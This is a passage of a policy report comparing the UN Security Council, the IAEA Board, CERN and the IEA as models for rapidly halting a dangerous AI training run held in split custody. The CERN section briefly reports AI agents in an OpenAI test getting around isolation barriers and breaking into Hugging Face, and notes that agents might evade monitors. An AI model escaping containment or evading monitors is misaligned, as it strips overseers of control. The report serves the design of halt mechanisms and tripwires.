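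The Council might order a halt at a site in Japan within a day if none of the five permanent members vetoed it. The United States could veto an order to halt training at an American site, and a US government that wanted to stop the training would hardly need the Council's permission. The Council would therefore do the least to speed up a halt in the United States, where most of the chips are.

The Security Council could still help if two rivals were each willing to stop only if the other did too. It can bind every country at once, as it did with the trade ban on Iraq in 1990 and the rules on terrorist financing in 2001. To use it within hours, the rivals would need a draft resolution ready and some way to check that both had complied. They would also have to want the same thing. In April 2024, thirteen members supported a Japanese and American draft on preventing an arms race in outer space,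 but Russia vetoed it, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's practice.

The Council would find it harder to recognise the danger than in 1950 or 1990, when armies had crossed a border. Kroeker notes that no fixed criteria define a threat to peace, so members must debate both whether one exists and what to do about it. If they disagreed about an AI model as sharply as Anthropic and the US government did in June 2026, just deciding whether there was a threat could take weeks. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a country to the Council over nuclear matters, but no equivalent agency inspects AI training.

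The Council's voting rule prevents any one country from stopping a training run at will, since a halt takes nine votes. But any permanent member can veto a halt to a dangerous run, and can also veto the restart if the halt has no end date. Resolution 661 had no end date, so lifting its trade ban on Iraq required a new resolution that any permanent member could veto. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, nearly 13 years later, after a US-led invasion had removed Iraq's government. A mistaken halt to AI training could last as long if a rival of the project could veto the restart.

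An expiry date would solve this. If a halt lapsed after, say, seven days unless the Council renewed it, a country that wanted to extend it would need nine votes again and no veto. The Council has also used the veto deliberately, by arranging for sanctions on Iran to return unless it voted to keep them lifted, so that any permanent member could restore them by vetoing that vote.

### What the General Assembly can and cannot do

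When a veto blocks the Council, its members can send the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly created this route in November 1950, after the Soviet Union returned to the Council. Its "Uniting for Peace" resolution allows an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request by nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's vote to request a session is procedural, so a permanent member cannot veto it.

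The Council used this route over Ukraine. On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia's veto, eleven members voted to call an emergency session of the Assembly, which opened the next day. On 2 March, six days after the invasion began, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia stop using force and withdraw. The debate took about two of those six days, because any of the 193 members may ask to speak.

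Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly had no power to force it to. The Assembly can decide internal matters such as the UN's budget, but on peace and security it can only recommend measures, including the use of force. It cannot order a country to close a data centre or order others to stop supplying that country with chips.

Under split custody, though, a General Assembly recommendation could achieve more than it did in Ukraine, because the custodians would control parts of the cluster. The countries that wanted Russia to withdraw had no control over its army. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three custodians could stop the run, even if the country with the most chips objected. An Assembly vote might make it politically easier for hesitant governments to do so. The vote would help only if the run could not continue without their parts and the danger left them several days to act. Custodians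 with their own treaty could vote among themselves on the first day.

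## The IAEA Board of Governors in nuclear emergencies and disputes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. People who propose an international AI agency often use it as their model. Its Board of Governors decides by majority, no country has a veto, and in an emergency it can meet within a day or two. Yet the Board took nearly three and a half years to refer Iran to the UN Security Council the first time, and about seven years to refer a later dispute, which reached the Council in September 2026.

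### Who sits on the Board and how it votes

The Board has 35 member countries. The outgoing Board chooses 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all the IAEA's member states elects the other 22 by region. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024) lists five regular meetings a year.

Between those meetings, the chair, the Director General or any one Board member can call a special session. According to the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, members should get 72 hours' notice, but the chair can waive this in exceptional circumstances. A country outside the Board can call a session only on an urgent matter concerning inspections, so it usually asks a friendly member to call one.

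The Board passes a proposal if at least 24 of its 35 members are present and more vote for it than against it. Only a few matters, such as the budget and the choice of Director General, need a two-thirds majority. A simple majority can also limit speeches, or close a debate after hearing two objectors, so the Board can avoid a delay like the General Assembly's two days of speeches on Ukraine.

### What the Board can order

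The Board can give orders to the IAEA's staff, but its power over governments is much weaker. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it must call on that country to fix the breach "forthwith". It must also report the breach to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, but the Statute sets no deadline for doing so.

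If the country still does not comply within "a reasonable time", the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of any equipment or material supplied through the IAEA. Neither step has much effect on a country with its own nuclear industry. The Board can also recommend suspending the country's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds vote of the conference. The Board cannot close a plant, impose sanctions or force a country to admit inspectors.

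The Board's one way to save time is to demand urgent action from a country without waiting for arbitration. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement, which sets out what they declare and what inspectors may check. The standard agreement lets a country take most disputes to an arbitration panel, which could delay an inspection for months. But if the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that some action is "essential and urgent" to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, it can call for that action without delay, and the country must comply even if arbitration has begun.

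By contrast, the next clause of the standard agreement requires the Board to give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it before the Board reports that it cannot rule out diversion.

### North Korea in 51 days

The Board's fastest referral came after North Korea refused an inspection in 1993. Inspectors' samples had suggested in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had declared. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for more information and access to two further sites. North Korea refused, and Blix showed the Board American satellite photographs of the sites.

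An IAEA chronology records that on 25 February the Board decided access was "essential and urgent". On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board repeated its demand on 18 March and met again on 31 March, the deadline for letting the inspectors in. The next day it voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. The Independent reported that China and Libya voted against, and that the Board had never before referred a member in this way.

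The Board referred the case to the Security Council 51 days after the request for access, but inspectors still could not get into the two sites. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply. On 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, a day before it would have taken effect, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. In March 1994 the Board was still expressing "grave concern", a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1994).

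A deal with the United States later that year froze North Korea's plutonium programme and kept inspectors there to monitor the freeze. But in 2002 the IAEA still could not verify what North Korea had declared ten years earlier. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. The Board referred the country to the Council again on 12 February 2003, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

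### Iran's first referral, 2002–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. One was a plant at Natanz for enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran held a seat on the Board at the time. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003, and in June the Director General reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities.

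On 12 September 2003 the Board used the "essential and urgent" wording and gave Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully. In response, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany on 21 October that it would suspend enrichment and give a full account of its past work. In November the Board deplored Iran's breaches but avoided a formal finding of non-compliance, which would have obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council. The Board passed both the September and November resolutions without a vote.

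The suspension gradually broke down over the next two years of talks, and in August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment. On 24 September the Board formally found Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but did not set a date for reporting this to the Security Council. It referred Iran to the Council in a further resolution on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. The Council first ordered Iran to suspend enrichment on 31 July 2006 and imposed sanctions in December, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

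### Iran's second referral, 2019–2026

The later dispute began when inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Iran had not explained them by 17 November 2022, when the Board again called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent", according to VOA's *Urgent That Iran Complies With Nuclear Obligations*. Crisis Group recorded 26 votes for the resolution and 2 against, and reported that Iran's envoy complained it was political.

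On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent members a long report on Iran's failures. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and other targets the next morning. It had been preparing for months, so the vote probably did not cause the attack, but diplomats had no time to use the finding.

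The Board continued to put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by the four countries behind the resolutions, published by the UK government, lists the delays. The Board did not report Iran at its September 2025, November 2025 or March 2026 meetings. On 10 June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for another resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This resolution also used the "essential and urgent" wording to demand information and access, and again did not refer Iran to the Council. The Board referred Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, 454 days after the finding.

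| Case | First sign or request | Finding of non-compliance | Referral to the Security Council | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 9 February 1993 | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | 51 days |
| Iran, secret sites | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | Nearly 3½ years |
| Iran, uranium traces | 2019 | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | About 7 years |

By then the inspectors knew less about Iran's nuclear program than before the finding. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 attacks and has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed sites. The IAEA has been unable to check about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb.

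Iran's ambassador argued that the attacks had made safe access impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That is a fair point about the attacked sites, but it does not explain why Iran has also withheld updated reports on its nuclear material, or resolve the questions about the uranium traces, which Al-Monitor (2026) notes are older than the war.

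### Emergency sessions

The Board acts much faster after an attack, because any member can call a session and nobody has to prove a breach first.

| Emergency | Time until the Board met | What the Board did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian troops seize Chernobyl, 24 February 2022 | 6 days | Called on Russia to stop, by 26 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, on 3 March | Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 4 March |
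| Israel attacks Iran, 13 June 2025 | 3 days | Heard from Grossi; passed no resolution | The United States joined the attack on 22 June |
| The United States bombs three Iranian nuclear sites, 22 June 2025 | 1 day | Heard from Grossi; passed no resolution | Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
| The United States and Israel attack Iran, 28 February 2026 | 2 days | Heard from Grossi | Later strikes hit nuclear sites |
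| A drone hits the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, 17 May 2026 | 19 days | Discussed the attack | The wider dispute over Iran went to the regular meeting days later |

Ukraine was not on the Board in March 2022, so Canada and Poland requested the session on its behalf. Russia and China cast the only votes against the resolution. Either could have vetoed it in the Security Council, but the Board passed it a week after the invasion began. The Board could not make Russia comply, and Russia captured Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, the next day. IAEA inspectors reached the plant on 1 September, almost six months later, after Grossi had negotiated their access. They could observe and report on the plant, which remained under Russian control.

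In 2026 Russia requested a session on Saturday 28 February, after Iran had done the same, and the Board met on Monday, as Arab News' *UN nuclear agency holds special meeting on Iran* (2026) reports. That was less than the usual 72 hours' notice. Grossi told members that an IAEA emergency centre was already collecting information and a regional network was monitoring for radiation, according to a statement from the IAEA (2026). But Iran's nuclear regulator was not responding, so even the experts had only partial information.

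The Barakah strike shows that the rules alone do not ensure that the Board meets quickly. The drone hit a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter and started a fire, but radiation levels stayed normal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). The Security Council met two days later, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) shows. The Board did not meet until 5 June, at the request of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia (Farrey, 2026). Members probably saw little reason to hurry because no radiation had leaked.

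### Why a body without a veto can take years

Evidence that is hard to interpret causes part of the delay. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which Iran blamed on second-hand equipment from abroad. Two years later the IAEA concluded that the evidence mostly supported this explanation. The Board would have been wrong to treat the traces as proof of bomb-making, although Iran had concealed much else. The North Korean case moved faster because the Board had to establish only that North Korea had refused to let inspectors in, not how much plutonium existed.

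Members also want broad support, even though the rules do not require it, because a narrow vote gives the accused country grounds to challenge the decision. After the September 2026 referral, an Iranian spokesman pointed out that roughly a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). In 2003 the Board avoided open division by choosing milder language that everyone could accept, but this postponed the finding that mattered.

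The third cause is bargaining, because a threat to refer a country is useful in negotiations only until the Board carries it out. In 2003 Britain, France and Germany could offer Iran more time in return for suspending enrichment. In 2025 the Board deferred its report to give Iran a chance to change course. The sponsors conceded in September 2026 that the delay had not improved Iran's cooperation. They also called the report a "mandatory obligation", though the Board had by then deferred it for 15 months.

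A quicker referral might not have achieved much either. Russia and China voted against the September resolution and could veto any new measures in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", as Gauquelin and Zappei report in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The earlier UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 by a separate route. Pressure can also backfire, as it did when North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty 15 days after the Board's first urgent demand.

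The "essential and urgent" clause removed none of these obstacles. It prevents a country from using arbitration to stall, but arbitration did not delay any of these cases. Substantial cooperation followed only one of the four uses described here, in September 2003, when European governments were also offering Iran a deal.

### What an AI agency would inherit

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could probably convene its members in a day or two and pass a resolution over a powerful country's objections. The IAEA's Director General must notify the Board "as a matter of urgency" of anything that may require its intervention. A similar duty at the AI agency would help custodians who each see only part of the evidence.

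The voting rule would need more care. If the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan each had one vote under the Board's rules, six would have to attend. If three of those abstained, a vote of two to one could order a halt. This would help when most governments were unsure and unwilling to commit themselves, but it would also make a false halt easier. If the founders kept the plan's weighted votes, the United States would hold 52% and, under majority voting, could order or block a halt alone, even though the treaty mentioned no veto.

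Another Board rule could make it hard for custodians to correct a mistake. Once the Board has adopted or rejected a proposal, it cannot reconsider it for four months without a two-thirds vote. If the same rule applied to AI, a bare majority could order a halt, but reversing it would take a two-thirds vote for the next four months, which is longer than a 100-day training run. A failed vote to halt could also block another attempt, even if the evidence had since become clearer. Members might get round the rule by drafting a different proposal, but in an emergency they would not want to argue about whether it was different enough.

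They would also need to get such details right at the start. A change to the IAEA's Statute takes effect only after two-thirds of all member states ratify it. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board, but it was still not in force in 2024, according to an IAEA leaflet urging governments to accept it.

The Board's standing duty to report has no deadline, and members were able to put it off at meeting after meeting. An AI treaty could set a deadline of hours and have the report go out automatically when it expired. It could also make refusing access a breach in itself, which worked in the North Korean case. If a custodian kept inspectors away from its data centre for longer than, say, six hours, the other parties could act without first agreeing on what the model was doing.

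That would speed up the decision, but someone would still have to stop the chips. The IAEA's Statute provides for a stronger arrangement, which governments have hardly used. Countries can place nuclear material in the agency's stores, and the Board decides how it is used. The agency must spread dangerous material geographically so that no one country or region holds a large concentration. This is an early form of split custody. An AI agency that held some of the keys needed for each stage of a run could enforce a halt by withholding them. It would have to receive the keys before training began, while governments were still willing to hand them over.

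## CERN: a council of governments and a machine that stops itself

People who want governments to develop AI together often propose CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Unlike the IAEA, CERN owns the equipment it oversees and employs the people who run it. Its governing Council took 12 days to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and nearly two years to decide to end cooperation with Russia. But CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, can stop itself in about a quarter of a millisecond because stopping it doesn't require a vote.

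### What the Council decides

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote on the Council and sends up to two delegates. The Council sets policy and approves the research programmes and the budget. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, but changing a programme needs two-thirds of all members, so abstaining on such a change has the same effect as voting against it.

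CERN's Director-General manages the laboratory, prepares proposals for the Council and carries out its decisions (Favre, 2017, *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*). The Council can delegate further powers to the Director-General by a two-thirds vote, so CERN has a legal basis for delegating authority in advance. Under the Convention, the Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government. A minister who wanted the collider stopped would have no right to order its operators to stop it and would have to persuade the Council.

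CERN runs the whole collider, even though the machine crosses the border between Switzerland and France. A training run spread over nine countries would instead have operators in each country, subject to that country's laws.

### The Council's response to the invasion of Ukraine

Russia was an observer at CERN, entitled to attend Council sessions but not to vote. The Council cut its ties with Russia in stages.

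| Date | Step | Days since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | The Council suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations | 12 |
| 25 March 2022 | It suspends joint events and stops accepting new researchers from Russian institutions | 29 |
| 16 June 2022 | It declares that it intends to let the cooperation agreement expire | 112 |
| 15 December 2023 | It votes to end the agreement | 659 |
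| 30 November 2024 | Cooperation ends | 1,010 |

The CERN Council made its first decision, a resolution published by CERN (2022), in an extraordinary session. The invasion of Ukraine was immediately obvious, and delegates did not have to travel because the Council did not meet in person until that September. Even so, the 23 members took twice as long to reach their decision as the UN General Assembly took to condemn the invasion.

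CERN's management acted sooner on some matters. CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records that on 25 March the Council commended the management for steps it had already taken, including suspending exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus.

The Council had practical reasons to hesitate before ending all cooperation. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that about 850 scientists from Russia and Belarus were still working with CERN in August 2023, and that CERN considered 55 of them "mission critical" for the collider. In October the Council postponed the decision until its last meeting of the year.

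CERN's cooperation agreements renew automatically, normally for five years, unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus would expire on 27 June 2024, so the Council had to give notice by 27 December 2023. It voted 12 days before that deadline. According to The Geneva Observer, 17 members voted to end cooperation and six abstained. The proposal needed 16 votes, which is two-thirds of 23 rounded up, so it would have failed if two of the 17 had abstained. The Council kept its separate agreement with an international research institute in Dubna, near Moscow.

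The 659 days are a poor guide to how the Council would handle a dangerous machine, because the Council was imposing a political sanction and waiting did not put anyone at CERN in danger. The 12 days are more informative, since most members wanted to act quickly and the sanctioned country had no vote. In an AI emergency, the country hosting the dangerous part of the run would probably have a vote and a reason to delay.

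### Who cut operations to save energy

In October 2022, during Europe's energy crisis, CERN (2022) announced that its accelerators would begin their winter stop on 28 November, two weeks early, and run 20% less in 2023. The documents indicate that management made this decision and the Council accepted it. According to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Ninth Session of the Council* (2022), the electricity supplier EDF had asked for the early stop, and the Council heard presentations on both measures in September. The record lists the Council's votes on other matters but none on these measures.

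*Highlights of the September Council week and other news* (Gianotti, Bello and colleagues, 2022) also lists the energy measures separately from the items the Council approved. The agenda in CERN's *Restricted Council* (2022) shows that in December the Council received a paper, for information only, on how the 20% cut would affect research. The Council could have objected, and it approved the 2023 budget knowing about the plans.

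Physics World's *CERN slashes experiment time next year by 20% as energy costs bite* (2022) reports that CERN postponed that year's collisions of lead nuclei and expected 20% less data in 2023. Mike Lamont, CERN's director of accelerators, called it "a relatively moderate hit". CERN's managers could evidently cut a fifth of a year's operation without a formal vote by governments. If an AI project's director had similar latitude, a temporary halt would not have to wait for the member governments to meet.

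### How the collider stops itself

The Large Hadron Collider is a ring 26.7 km around, about 100 m underground. Thousands of superconducting magnets steer two beams of protons in opposite directions until they collide. At the design energy, each beam stores as much energy as 80 kg of explosives. A stray beam could wreck part of the collider long before an operator noticed, so CERN built a system that stops the machine automatically.

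*Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016) describes this "beam interlock". It has 189 inputs from systems around the ring. Some monitor the magnets' power supplies or the valves in the vacuum pipe, and one makes sure that nobody is in the tunnel. About 4,000 detectors also measure how many particles the beam is losing. The beam may circulate only while the inputs permit it.

Seventeen controllers spread around the ring collect the inputs. Two loops for each beam, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, connect the controllers and carry the permission signal, so that a fault signal always has a short route. If an input switches off its permission signal, the loop breaks. Fast magnets then switch on during the next gap of three millionths of a second in the stream of protons and deflect the beam out of the ring. Other magnets sweep the beam across a carbon block 10 m long, because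 a beam hitting a single spot could drill metres into it.

All this takes at most about 270 millionths of a second, or three trips around the ring. That figure covers only carrying out the stop, not the time a monitor takes to detect the problem. The decision was made years earlier, when engineers chose the thresholds. CERN's *LHC Beam Interlock System* (2004) also requires any failure of the interlock itself to withdraw permission, so that it fails safely. Operators can also stop the beam by pressing a button.

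Restarting is deliberately slower. The control system blocks new beam until it has collected and analysed data from the stop and the operators have signed off the results. If the analysis finds a critical problem, only a protection expert can release the block. The operators then inject a beam too weak to cause damage, and add a stronger one only once the weak beam is circulating properly. All the inputs must also signal permission again.

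In the terms used for custodians, the collider follows a 189-of-189 rule: it runs only while all 189 inputs permit it, though none of those inputs is a government. Operators may override some of them, but only when the beam is too weak to do damage.

### False stops and missed dangers

Letting any one of 189 inputs stop the machine makes false stops likely, and a 5-of-5 rule for custodians would do the same. In 2012 about 14% of the collider's stops were false, caused by faults in the protection system itself. *Machine Protection System Availability (& Performance) 2010-12* (Todd, Apollonio and colleagues, 2013) attributes 82 stops to such faults and reports a similar share in each of the three years. About two-thirds came from the equipment that protects the superconducting magnets, which Wenninger attributes to radiation reaching the electronics.

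The 14% probably understates how often the collider stopped unnecessarily, because it leaves out stops in which the equipment worked as designed but the threshold was too cautious. About 20 times a year, for instance, specks of dust fell into the beam and scattered enough particles to trigger a stop. CERN raised many of its thresholds during those years as engineers learned what the machine could tolerate.

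In return, no beam loss damaged any component during the collider's first run, according to Wenninger, and *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) adds that there was no near miss.

The collider's worst accident happened in September 2008, nine days after beams first circulated. A badly soldered joint between two magnets failed during a test with no beam in the machine, so removing the beam could not have helped. After the resulting electric arc, 53 magnets had to be repaired or replaced, and the collider did not restart until November 2009. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) notes that far more helium escaped than was judged credible in an earlier risk analysis. CERN had underestimated this danger even though its engineers understood the physics very well.

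### Agreeing on what to measure

CERN's member states can leave the interlock to engineers partly because it measures things that nobody disputes, such as electric current and radiation. CERN can also test the interlock's limits. Its physicists fired protons into a target made of copper, steel and zinc to find out how much beam would damage copper. They found a damage limit of two trillion protons at the energy they used, and used that result to calculate how the limit would fall at higher energies. A panel of experts now recommends changes to thresholds to the management, which has accepted almost all of its recommendations.

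No experiment of this kind can establish how capable an AI model must be to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic and the US government could not agree whether Fable 5 was dangerous after both had seen the same examples. If a treaty set the threshold at a score on a hacking test, custodians could agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

They could more easily agree to check whether the run followed its rules. A tripwire could stop training if a computer in the cluster opened an unauthorised connection to the internet, or if a site stopped sending monitoring data. A tripwire on outside connections might have stopped OpenAI's test more than a month before its agents broke into Hugging Face, without anyone having to judge what the agents were doing. Tripwires would not catch a model that became dangerous while obeying every rule. Other agents might also get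 around the monitors, as OpenAI's got around the barriers meant to isolate them.

More monitors would help only if they failed for different reasons. Sakharov gives the chance that two safeguards both fail as q + (1 − q)ab, where q is the chance that one cause disables both, and a and b are the chances that each fails separately. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time, two independent ones would both fail once in 10,000 times. A shared cause that strikes once in 1,000 times makes a double failure 11 times as likely. Nine governments that used the same test to check a model would risk this kind of shared failure.

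Sakharov also points out that a safeguard must act before the damage becomes irreversible. Physicists can estimate how much time they have after a magnet fails. Custodians could practise a halt and time it, but they could not be sure how long they would have before a dangerous model caused irreversible damage.

### What a stop costs

A false stop at the collider loses some hours of data, but the experiment can continue once CERN refills the ring with new protons. In 2012, beams collided for about six hours on average before a session ended; the ideal was eight to twelve.

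A training run could restart just as easily from a saved copy of the weights, provided that nobody had to negotiate. Suppose a 100-day run suffered 40 false halts. If each took three hours to check and restart, the project would lose 120 hours, or 5% of its schedule. If each restart needed three days of talks between governments, the project would lose 120 days, more than the length of the run. Automatic halts would be tolerable only if custodians agreed in advance on a checklist for restarting and on who may sign it. Stock exchanges that halt trading automatically also set the terms for reopening in advance.

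Even a short halt would do more harm if a rival project were close behind. No other collider came near the energy of CERN's, so physicists could accept a lost day without fearing that another project would overtake them.

CERN also increased the beam's energy in stages. In 2010 it planned to run for four weeks at an energy other accelerators had already reached, then undergo an outside review before going higher. Custodians could likewise test their tripwire early in training, while the model was still weak and a mistake would do little harm.

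### Who gains from a stop

CERN's Convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A stop therefore delays the same research for every member, and no member gains an advantage over the others by causing one.

An AI project would produce weights with great commercial and military value. A member whose own companies were building a competing model could benefit from each day that the shared training run was halted. If that member controlled one of the sensors, it could fake an alarm at any time and blame a fault. Each country could therefore use its sensors to block training even if a treaty abolished every formal veto.

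CERN avoids this because its staff answer to the organisation, but it also trusts them more than rival governments might. In the years Wenninger describes, the expert responsible for each protection system usually tested it, without an independent check. An AI project would need inspectors from several countries at each site. It could also require two of three sensors, run by different custodians, to agree before a halt. That would prevent one country from triggering a halt alone with a false reading, though two faulty or rigged sensors could then block a necessary halt.

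CERN's practice of recording every stop would also help. The collider's systems store time-stamped data from just before each stop, so experts can work out which signal came first and why. If an AI cluster kept similar records and sent copies to every custodian at once, a country that faked an alarm would risk being caught. A first false alarm might still succeed, but the other custodians could replace the sensor before the country tried again.

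## The oil-sharing treaty with a 7% trigger

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an organisation of industrialised countries, unrelated to the nuclear agency IAEA. Under its treaty, if the members lose 7% of their oil supply, they must cut consumption and share what is left, unless a large majority votes against it. Nobody has ever activated this emergency trigger, even in 2026, when war in the Gulf caused the largest loss of oil supply on record. The members instead agreed to release oil from their reserves, 11 days after the war began.

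### A clock that runs unless governments stop it

During the oil crisis of 1973–74, industrial countries failed to reach the unanimous agreement they needed to respond together. According to the IEA's official history of its first twenty years, published in 1994, the founders wanted a system that would start without a new political decision in each emergency. They combined a trigger set in advance with a reverse vote, in which members vote to stop the response rather than to start it.

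The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as amended in 2022 and published on the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv, sets three thresholds, all measured against average daily consumption over a recent period of four quarters. If the group loses oil supplies equal to 7% of that average, every member must cut its consumption by 7% and share the available oil. At 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. If a single country would have to cut its consumption by more than 7%, the others must make up the loss beyond that level. An expected loss counts as well as an actual one, so members can act before supplies fall.

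The agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, must make a finding when a loss reaches one of these levels, and that finding starts the time limit for the next steps. In practice, the executive director makes the decision, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role*.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest time after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretariat reports its finding to members | Immediately | Day 0 |
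| A committee of senior officials meets to check the data | 48 hours | Day 2 |
| The committee reports to the Governing Board, on which every member sits | 48 hours | Day 4 |
| The Board meets | 48 hours | Day 6 |
| The Board's time to vote against activation runs out | 48 hours | Day 8 |
| Members put the emergency measures into effect | 15 days | Day 23 |

According to the IEA's history, members would take 24 days to act in the worst case, but could in theory act on the first day if they all agreed.

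Stopping an activation is hard. On the 2022 voting weights, at least 23 of the 30 listed countries must vote against a group-wide activation, and they must hold 60% of a combined count that gives extra votes to large oil consumers. Absent and abstaining countries therefore help the activation go ahead. The United States, with 45 of the 190 combined votes, can neither stop an activation nor save one alone. If only one country is short of oil, 27 of the 30 must vote to refuse help, so that country needs only three allies to prevent a refusal.

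This protection depends on the Secretariat making a finding. Any member may ask for one, and if none comes within 72 hours, that member can take its case to the committee and then to the Board. This takes up to six more days, and the measures then go ahead only if a majority votes for them. If the Board is deadlocked, the measures take effect only if the Secretariat has made a finding, so the official who makes it has more influence than most of the governments that vote.

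A mistaken decision is also easier to reverse under the treaty than it was under the open-ended UN sanctions on Iraq. Once the Secretariat finds that the shortage has eased, the measures end unless a special majority votes to keep them.

### Sweden's request in 1979

Judging whether a loss has reached the 7% threshold takes more than arithmetic. The Secretariat can work out normal supplies from statistics, but to estimate the loss it has to combine forecasts with information from companies and diplomats, and subtract any extra oil that other producers can provide. The US government's auditors, the GAO, reported in 1981 that data errors were among several problems that raised serious questions about whether the system would work.

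The first test came after the Iranian revolution nearly stopped Iran's oil exports in December 1978. By March 1979 the Secretariat estimated that the group had lost less than 7%, but that some members had lost more. The Governing Board agreed to reduce demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5% of consumption. It did not make the target legally binding or assign each country a share. Oil prices roughly doubled that year.

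In May 1979 Sweden asked the Board to activate the single-country trigger. It was the only formal request in the agency's first twenty years. Sweden's shortfall exceeded 7%, according to the IEA history, but the Board found too little support for activation and sent the case back to the Secretariat. Secretariat officials attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, technical problems and Sweden's own price controls. In June several oil companies said they were willing to consider helping, and the shortage soon eased.

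The other members reasonably objected that price controls can create a shortage, because companies prefer to sell where prices are higher. Sweden's partners might fairly refuse to make up for such a shortage, but the treaty made no exception for shortages that a country had helped to cause. In June 1980 the executive director, Ulf Lantzke, set out some exceptions in a letter that the Board had requested. He wrote that the system was meant for wars, natural disasters and deliberate export cuts, not for strikes, normal market fluctuations or shortages that would soon end. The Board later told the Secretariat to follow the letter, which narrowed the trigger without amending the treaty.

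That autumn the Iran–Iraq war removed about 4 million barrels a day from the market. In December, ministers agreed to draw on stocks, discourage purchases at inflated prices and help the countries shortest of oil. They said one purpose was to keep any member from being able to justify using the single-country trigger. Turkey also reported a serious shortage, but a pipeline began bringing it more oil in January 1981, before the agency had to decide what to do.

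### Why governments came to prefer releasing stocks

The crisis of 1979–81 showed that a supply loss well below 7% could do severe economic damage. It also made sharing look like a clumsy remedy. Sharing might require ordering companies to divert cargoes, which could lead to disputes over price and liability, and the GAO noted that in most disruptions the United States would have to give up oil to others. By contrast, governments could quickly sell oil from their growing reserves, which might calm buyers before any oil arrived.

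In 1984 the Board adopted a flexible procedure for releasing stocks together. According to the IEA's history, this sacrificed the treaty's "fail-safe" feature, because governments again had to take a political decision. In 1995 the Board decided that even if a loss reached 7%, it would normally consider stock releases and other measures before oil sharing. The Secretariat would also take those measures into account when reporting whether the threshold had been reached. This gave the agency a standing reason not to use the treaty's sharing system, although the treaty's wording stayed the same.

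The flexible procedure keeps some of the reverse vote's speed. Staff assess the market and the executive director then consults the Board, according to an IEA brochure (2013). The director may go ahead if members agree or do not object by a set deadline, according to a description that Kearney reposted.

The speed of joint releases has varied widely.

| Crisis | Decision to release | Time taken |
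|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | 17 January 1991 | 168 days, but the same day that the bombing of Iraq began |
| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 days |
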